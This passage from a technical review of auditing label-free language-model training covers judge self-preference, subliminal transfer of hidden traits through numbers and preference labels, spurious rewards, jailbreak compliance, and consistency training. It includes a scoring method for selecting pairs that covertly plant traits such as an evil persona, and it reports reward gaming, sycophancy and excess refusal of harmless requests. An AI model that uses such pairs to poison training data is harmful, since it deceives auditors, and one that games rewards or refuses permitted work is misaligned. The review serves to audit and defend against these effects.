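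To avoid this cancellation, researchers often look only at the 30 cases where the judge's own answer is worse. But in those cases the noisy judge and the self-favouring judge look identical, because each picks its own answer 10 times. An auditor can test whether authorship matters by replacing the judge's 30 bad answers with another model's bad answers to the same questions. If the judge picks 9 of those, authorship explains only about one of its 10 mistakes.

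### Studies that found a strong preference

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model answered with reasons, then compared its own answer with another model's in pairs where only one was correct. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was correct in 66% of them, a self-preference of 7 points. Weaker models underrated themselves, often preferring another model's reasoning even when their own answer was correct.

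A judge seems to favour its own answers partly because it recognises its own text. When the researchers replaced two words in a judge's wrong answer with synonyms, the judge picked that answer less often. They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the judge tended to pick the answer that matched its own choice. Disguising authorship can't prevent this, because rewording an answer doesn't change whether it matches the judge's choice.

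Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective criteria remove the bias. Twelve judges decided whether computer programs passed particular tests, and the researchers knew the true results. For tests that a program had failed, they measured how often each judge marked them as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges, and about 20 for GPT-5.

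That figure exaggerates the problem. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it probably passed very few of other models' failures, and dividing by that small number makes the ratio large. The ratio also compares different kinds of failures, because GPT-5's own programs fail on problems that are hard for GPT-5, while many failures by weaker models are easier to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio doesn't include that control. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

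*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments concern a model's name and maker, not its answers. In one task, a model matched its own name or a competitor's to positive and negative words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves 87% to 98% of the time. GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers used its API, where no instruction told it that it was ChatGPT. The preference returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was Gemini or Claude. This is weak evidence about judges that compare unlabelled answers, but it is a good reason to remove model names from anything a judge reads.

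### What survives better controls

The replacement test described above comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they found other models' answers that had also lost to the reference. They measured how much more often the judge chose its own bad answer than the other models' bad answers.

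Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about questions the judges themselves had answered badly. On mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33% of the time but chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. When they accounted for this uncertainty, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

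The paper's abstract uses the 89.6% figure for a different quantity, but its introduction and conclusion use it as described here. The figure is an average of percentage reductions, and a judge that ends up favouring other models' answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%. If reductions were capped at 100%, the average would be roughly 85%.

Some judges also had a large remaining bias that the average doesn't show. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 23 points. These figures come from only 50 and 58 questions, respectively, but larger models generally kept more of their self-preference, and developers are most likely to use larger models as judges.

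The control changes the explanation for a judge's mistakes but not the number of mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B still prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 62% of the time on those questions, whether the cause is authorship, uncertainty or a misconception it shares with other models. Because these causes need different remedies, hiding authorship would help with only part of the problem, and the rest requires a judge that can answer the questions.

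*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against other models' answers that scored within 0.25 points of them. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they counted how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers in the pair.

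LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, so its self-preference was +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer both times in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%, so its self-preference was −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no significant preference.

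The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the rate at which the judge makes a consistent choice, which corrects for indecision. A judge that likes bullet points and uses many of them will still seem to favour its own answers, even if it likes other models' bullet points just as much. The quality scores are also uncertain, because the two scoring models' ratings had a correlation of only 0.66.

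Even so, an auditor can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount, because some models favor their own answers and others are biased against them. The direction may also vary between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers in this study, but in the programming test by Pombal and colleagues, it wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models.

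*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that a draft broke an IFEval instruction, such as to write everything in capitals, and that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family then each accepted or rejected the edit.

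Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the test found no clear effect of authorship. It can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The result depends partly on which other models were used, since their rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% across the four groups of drafts. Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few mistakes on this benchmark.

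This null result fits the weak effects Pombal and colleagues found on the same benchmark. It offers little reassurance about judges of alignment behaviour, because a judge can easily check whether a text is all in capitals but has more difficulty checking a moral judgement or a program that it failed to write correctly.

### Whether repeated rounds amplify a trait

A bias that does little harm in one round of training could grow over ten. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier claims of such growth. Ren and colleagues (2024) proved, in an idealised theory of learning, that repeated training amplifies a model's existing biases. Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a political bias grow in GPT-2, an early language model, as it trained on articles it had written. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on their own outputs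 came to favour their own writing more.

Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly did not grow stronger when each model produced the training data for the next. They first gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, by training them on a small set of examples. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in round four or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

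| What the model learned in each round | Where each round started | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate the previous model's chat answers | Original model | Usually persisted or faded |
| To imitate the previous model's documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| To prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's, using DPO | Previous model | Often grew, across a wide range of settings |
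| The same preference, using DPO | Original model | Rarely grew, and stopped after the second round |

The few cases in which a trait grew under imitation were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but nearly vanished by round six when they used 26. It also failed to grow in all 10 repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds. The text tended to get worse as a trait grew, and the most superstitious model ended up writing little except emoji.

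A model that imitates a target imperfectly tends to lose part of it. The DPO runs instead moved each model further from the original, and the changes accumulated when each round continued from the last. The models remained fairly coherent as the trait grew, although their sentences became very short.

In these DPO runs, the researchers always labelled the newer model's answer as better, to represent users who prefer the latest version, so no judge was involved. A self-rewarding loop also continues from the previous model, but both answers in each pair come from the same model. A trait should therefore grow only if the judge keeps giving higher scores to the answers that show it. A judge that consistently rewards flattery could make the model more flattering, while one whose mistakes vary from prompt to prompt probably would not.

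Developers can limit growth by restarting each round from the original model. Auditors should compare each round with the original model as well as the previous round, because five successive increases of 4 points might each look like noise but add up to 20 points. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they don't show how a large commercial training run would behave.

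### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that never mention it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
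2. They discard every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", which is the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

In one of these repetitions, numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Both teacher and student were Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the Qwen model.

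Earlier explanations of the effect depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, or at least a similar internal structure. Because a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, training that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's can also make its answers about animals more like the teacher's. In a model with different parameters, training on the same numbers would have different side effects.

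*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the points in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. These make up only about 5% to 18% of the data. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. The wolf-loving student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time without the standard opening instruction used in its training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small add-on. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may go too far, because full training can need a different learning rate or more data, so the effect's absence under one set of choices doesn't show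 that full training is safe.

A model can also pass on a trait through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Training on the paraphrases made student models choose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often, though the effect for owls was not significant.

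### Hidden traits in preference labels

In much label-free training, the model learns from its own answers and a judge only ranks them. The judge then has less room to pass on a hidden trait, because it adds just one bit of information per preference pair. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one bit per pair is enough to transmit a trait.

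A student with no special instruction wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Using another copy of the same model as the judge, the researchers measured how much telling it to love cats changed the probability it gave each sequence. The sequence that gained most became the preferred answer, and the one that gained least became the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and training on the same pairs with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.9 points. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. But the researchers built the pairs to isolate the effect of the instruction, which an ordinary judge's ranking would not do.

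*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a more typical arrangement, with one judge's full score as the reward. Small Llama and Qwen student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the judge's score was the probability it gave to each text. The researchers compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, the student's preferences clearly moved towards its judge's animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared.

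The effects were small. A result of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale means the odds of one animal over the other differ by about 7% between the two runs. If one student picked each animal half the time, the other would pick its judge's favourite about 52% of the time. In several combinations, the shift showed up in the student's probabilities but not in its answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that undesirable tendencies did carry over into the students' answers.

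A shared starting model isn't always necessary. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with ordinary preference pairs and selected those that fitted a hidden instruction. Their score for a pair is

score = log(P′₊ ÷ P₊) − log(P′₋ ÷ P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ are a model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and P′₊ and P′₋ are its probabilities for the same answers when it has the hidden instruction. Suppose the instruction is to reply in Spanish and both answers are in English. If it makes the preferred answer half as likely and the rejected answer a third as likely, the score is log(1/2) − log(1/3), or about 0.41. The pair slightly favours the instruction, although neither answer contains any Spanish.

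Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs replied in Spanish, even students from a different model family. The method also worked for other traits, including an evil ruler persona. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that such pairs strengthen the chosen trait more than a random selection from the same dataset does.

A judge identical to the student has no hidden trait to pass on, because the student already has the same traits. But label-free methods often give the judge a rubric or a constitution that the student doesn't see. The judge then behaves differently from the student while sharing its starting model, much like the cat-loving judge. Training might pass on unintended effects of the prompt, although these experiments did not test this with a real constitution.

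### What an auditor can miss by reading the data

These results limit what an auditor can learn from reading preference pairs, even with another model's help. Suppose that each of 10,000 pairs pushes a model 0.05 units towards a trait and one unit in a random, unrelated direction. The pushes towards the trait add up to 500 units, while the unrelated pushes mostly cancel out, leaving about 100. In any single pair, the push towards the trait is a twentieth the size of the unrelated push, so an auditor could read every pair and find nothing suspicious. Filtering out every mention of the trait wouldn't help, since the pairs may never mention it.

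An auditor can learn more from how the data affect a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, shifted a teacher's internal activations in a chosen direction and had it generate training data. The gradients from those data correlated with that direction, which suggests that auditors could look for hidden traits in gradients. An auditor who suspects a particular trait can also write an instruction for it and use the scoring formula above to test whether the preferred answers fit that instruction unusually well. This requires a guess about the trait, although tools that summarise preference data may be able to suggest candidates.

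Auditors also need records of which model judged the answers and what instructions it had, since the same pairs in the same order could come from a neutral judge or a biased one. They should test the trained model on subjects absent from the training data. They should also measure its probabilities as well as its sampled answers, because a change from 50% to 52% would be indistinguishable from chance in a few hundred answers.

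## Controlled tests for side effects

Like the gains from DLMA, a side effect can come from parts of the training other than the preference signal. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests before majority-vote training on mathematics problems and 22% afterwards. The rise may have been caused by the votes, the mathematics prompts, the required answer format, or a few hundred training steps with any reward. An auditor can separate these explanations by training more copies of the model, changing only the reward.

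### Four versions of one model

The basic experiment compares four versions of the same starting model. One gets no further training. The other three train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with the label-free reward, one with a gold reward for correct answers, and one with a random reward decided by a coin flip. For example, the untrained version might comply with 10% of harmful requests, the random version with 13%, the gold version with 15% and the label-free version with 22%.

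| Comparison | Difference | Explanation it rules out, if the difference is real |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free and untrained | 12 points | The model behaved this way from the start |
| Random and untrained | 3 points | Training changes nothing unless the reward is meaningful |
| Label-free and random | 9 points | Any reward would have had the same effect |
| Label-free and gold | 7 points | Any successful training on these problems would have had the same effect |

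If the gold version had also reached 22%, the missing labels would not be the cause of the side effect, but the developers would still need to fix it.

A random reward is an imperfect placebo because its updates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. After the same number of steps, it has usually moved the model less than a consistent reward would. An auditor can therefore add a version trained on a consistent reward that ignores correctness, such as one for putting the final answer in a box. On alignment prompts, the gold version requires somebody to judge the answers, so the full experiment is easiest when the training prompts are mathematics problems and the auditor measures alignment behaviour only afterwards.

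### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how misleading a comparison without the random version can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, its accuracy had risen with every reward they tried:

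| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer from before training | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on majority votes improved the starting model by 27.1 points, but training on a random reward improved it by 21.4. Without the random-reward comparison, a reader would have credited the whole gain to the votes.

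OLMo and Llama models, by contrast, mostly improved little or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. Even for the Qwen model, gold labels had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Random rewards improved accuracy partly because they made the Qwen model write Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy without any training, by making the model start each answer with a sentence about using Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is about 70% of the gain from random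 rewards.

The untrained version therefore needs a good prompt, or the comparison will overstate every trained version's improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the gain from putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that much of the Qwen model's apparent improvement only brought it up to the accuracy it already had without the official chat format.

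It is less clear why a coin-flip reward would strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Over many random rises and falls, words that were already likely would tend to gain probability, sharpening the model's output even though the reward carries no information.

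Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs on the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no gain in their main runs without clipping. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the clipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the signal averages out to zero under a random reward, so a small but consistent effect from clipping could still matter more over hundreds of updates.

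Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems had appeared in the model's training data. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems from this partial text. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that meaningless rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

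Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions. In one run without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on this benchmark. A smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model gained less, which is better evidence for their view because it suggests that contamination isn't sufficient.

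Their own theory is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If *c* of *G* responses are correct, the expected damage is

*c*(*G* − *c*) ÷ *G*

For 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same expression gives the size of the signal that gold labels would have provided, so on average a random reward destroys that whole signal for strong and weak models alike. Strong models lose less only because gold labels would have given them a smaller signal, and this does not explain why they would improve.

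The newest evidence suggests the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected text. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Memorised answers can't explain the gains, since the problems were new.

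This seems to contradict the result on generated arithmetic from Wu and colleagues, but the runs varied widely. In one group of 16 runs with the same settings, the average gain was 4.5 points, while the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A researcher who ran each reward once could easily report either a large gain or none, so an auditor has to train each version several times and compare the groups.

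The prompts need to match closely too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One run with random rewards then rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the cause of these gains as unsettled, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

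### Majority votes and harmful requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured how majority-vote training affects refusals. They trained five chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Before and after training, they gave each model three sets of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They used a safety classifier, LlamaGuard3-8B, to measure how often the model complied.

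Training on mathematics alone had little effect in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, where compliance changed by no more than 6 percentage points. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose compliance on the WildJailbreak set fell from 35% to 5%.

Khattar and colleagues then added 60 jailbreak prompts to the training data for every 100 mathematics problems, so the majority vote also rewarded responses to harmful requests. They tested the models on other jailbreak prompts from the same set. The table shows compliance before and after training.

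| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Compliance fell in 13 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The researchers conclude that training strengthens whatever the model already does most often. This explanation fits the models that mostly refused at first. It also predicts a rise in the three cases that started with compliance above 50%, but compliance rose in only one of them, hardly changed in another and fell to zero in the third.

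The way the software extracts answers may explain the mismatch. Responses to jailbreak prompts have no final number to compare in the vote, so the software used the last token of each response, roughly its last word, as the "answer". Refusals tend to end in similar phrases, such as "I'm sorry", while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply and 17 refuse. If all the refusals have the same ending and at most 9 compliant responses share any one ending, refusal wins the vote, and training makes it more common even though nearly three-quarters of the responses complied.

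Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals strengthened more than compliance did. It also means the vote never measured the behaviour that changed. In some preliminary runs, they gave every response without a number the same blank label, and refusals often strengthened further, though not for every model and jailbreak set. One possible reason is that detailed harmful instructions often contain numbers, so compliant responses would get different labels while refusals shared the blank one. A developer choosing between these rules only for mathematics would have had no reason to expect either effect.

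A further test supports the idea that the votes on jailbreak prompts caused the change. The researchers gave no reward when the winning answer wasn't a number. For the smallest Qwen model, with JailbreakV-28k prompts in the mix, this prevented both the fall in compliance and the accompanying loss in mathematics.

Harmless training prompts had the opposite effect on safety. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreak prompts, compliance on JailbreakV-28k rose by 2 to 16 percentage points in all five models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the largest rise, from 4% to 20%. The researchers suggest that the models learned to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones.

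Adding either jailbreak prompts or ordinary instructions to the training data reduced the gains in mathematics. The larger Qwen model improved from 24.0% to 37.7% when it trained on mathematics alone, but reached 32.3% to 36.0% with jailbreak prompts and 33.7% with ordinary instructions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended below its starting accuracy in every mixture. The smallest Llama model often wrote that a question was "a classic problem" and that the answer was 0. This resembles the failure described earlier, in which a model earns a perfect majority-vote reward by answering "0" to everything.

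A model in that condition may also look safer than it is. A harmful-content classifier will count a stock phrase as safe, so a fall in compliance could mean either that the model has learned to refuse or that it has stopped answering properly. The experiments did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The study had an untrained version and a version trained only on mathematics, but no versions trained with gold or random rewards. These missing controls matter most for the ordinary instructions. Khattar and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary instruction training also made models more harmful, so a version trained on good human-written answers might have shown the same rise. There is also no particular reason for two good answers to an open-ended request to end in the same word, so the vote on those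 prompts may have been little better than random. A random-reward version would show whether the votes contributed anything.

Other details make the smaller differences hard to interpret. The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250, to give the models a similar amount of mathematics. At the stated proportions, that equals about 219 steps of the original run, so slightly less practice may account for part of the loss. The reported starting values also vary. On the Llama Artifacts prompts, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model complies 76% of the time in one comparison and 82% in another, perhaps because the test prompts differed. This six-point gap is half the size of the only reported rise in compliance.

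### Consistency training and its cost

Consistency training targets alignment behaviour directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their main method has three steps:

1. Give the model a plain prompt, such as a direct request for bomb-making instructions, and save its response.
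2. Wrap the same request in a jailbreak, for example by asking the model to play a character who never refuses.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

For sycophancy, the wrapper is a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. A second method trains the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain prompt.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions. On jailbreaks, training on responses was much stronger. On one test set, ClearHarm, it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The same training made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. The averages over two attack sets and two sets of harmless requests show the trade-off:

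| Training target | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Saved responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Internal activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The harmless sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Irpan and colleagues note that other settings improved safety less but had a smaller side effect, and that developers normally add training examples of harmless requests to limit it. Every jailbreak example in their training data ended in a refusal, so some excess caution is unsurprising.

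They also compared training on the model's own responses with training on responses from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. This partly serves the purpose of a gold-reward version, because it changes the source of the target responses and keeps the rest of the training similar. The model trained on the older responses answered significantly more of one set of harmless requests, so the model's own responses were not clearly a better target for jailbreaks. They were clearly better for sycophancy, but the older responses in that comparison came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

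The method is only partly label-free, because the researchers kept only the jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They dropped the others, since training on them could have made the model consistently unsafe. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states a similar concern in its title. A test for sycophancy should therefore include users who are right. A model that has learned to disregard users' opinions altogether will do badly when a user correctly points out an error, as a model that always agrees does when the user is wrong.

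A later version of the method may have milder side effects. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) based its jailbreak training on just 100 harmful prompts and their jailbroken variants. But a model can keep its scores on knowledge tests while refusing more harmless requests, so an auditor has to measure both.

### Diversity, values and calibration

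Some side effects do not show up in any single answer. If a model suggests the same good idea every time users ask for help with a wedding toast, a judge who reads one response per prompt will still rate it highly. Majority-vote training rewards agreement among responses, so a loss of diversity is one of the easier side effects to predict.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured diversity by sampling 16 responses to each prompt, comparing their meanings, checking whether one implied another, and counting distinct word sequences. The average of the three measures was similar across training methods, but the comparison of meanings alone showed differences that the average hid. All the methods used preference labels, so the results apply to measuring diversity, not to label-free training. A gold-reward version is also useful here, because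 training on correct answers makes responses more alike too.

Political and social values may shift through a similar process. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%. They then counted how many of the model's answers matched each group and calculated

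agreement = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If 70% of the training examples favour group 1 and the model's agreement score is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. All the models and training methods amplified it on questions covered in training, and the models' answers to other questions shifted in the same direction but by less. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so an auditor who tests only one style of answering could miss it.

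Such a shift can be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues took a model that already favoured one party and gave it further preference training with DPO on perfectly balanced examples, but it stayed close to its earlier position. Pseudo-labels can also lean towards one side, as when the method described earlier marked politically liberal answers as correct, and training might amplify that lean in the same way. But this experiment used survey answers as labels, so it doesn't show that a model's own labels would have the same effect.

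Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. A standard measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model is 90% confident in 600 answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% confident in another 400, of which 58% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. Majority-vote and confidence rewards should tend to increase this error, because they can make a model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

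There is little direct evidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its calibration error was 0.103 after this training, compared with 0.097 before it and 0.099 for a version trained on ordinary correct answers. Chance alone would produce a change from the starting model at least this large 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not detect the calibration collapse described in the paper's title.

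The experiment did not show that calibration is safe either. Sahoo trained one model once with the sycophantic reward, for only two passes through the data, and the model had often resisted the planted answers beforehand. Sahoo also deliberately designed the reward to be harmful, so the result is weak evidence about label-free training in either direction. The version trained on correct answers is still a useful control, because about a third of the small measured rise also occurred there, without any reward for sycophancy.

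### Judges' errors and false alarms

Most of these tests rely on a model to judge the answers, and its errors can hide a side effect or create one. Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, the judge will report

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

If training doubles the true rate from 2% to 4%, the judge's reported rate rises from 6.7% to 8.4%. Both reported rates are much too high, but the 1.7-point increase is close to the true increase of 2 points. Comparing versions of a model therefore removes much of a judge's error, provided that the judge makes the same errors on every version.

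Training can change how a model writes, which can change how often the judge makes mistakes. If the new style leads the judge to flag 8% of harmless responses instead of 5%, the reported rate of harmful responses rises from 6.7% to 9.6%, even though the true rate is still 2%. To check for this, people need to label a sample of responses from each version of the model, including some that the judge passed.

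A judge's reliability also varies between behaviours. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with human annotators on 1,920 responses. The two agreed 98.4% of the time on safety, 77.6% on factual accuracy and only 63.2% on conciseness. A small change in conciseness measured by that judge would be weak evidence of a real change. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether responses were refusals, including responses from models trained from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. This is a fairly easy judgement, but the judge did not assess how good the answers were.

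Testing many behaviours at once also makes false alarms likely. Researchers often call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. An auditor who runs 40 such tests on a model that training hasn't changed will get 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Comparing several versions of a model on every behaviour multiplies the number of tests.

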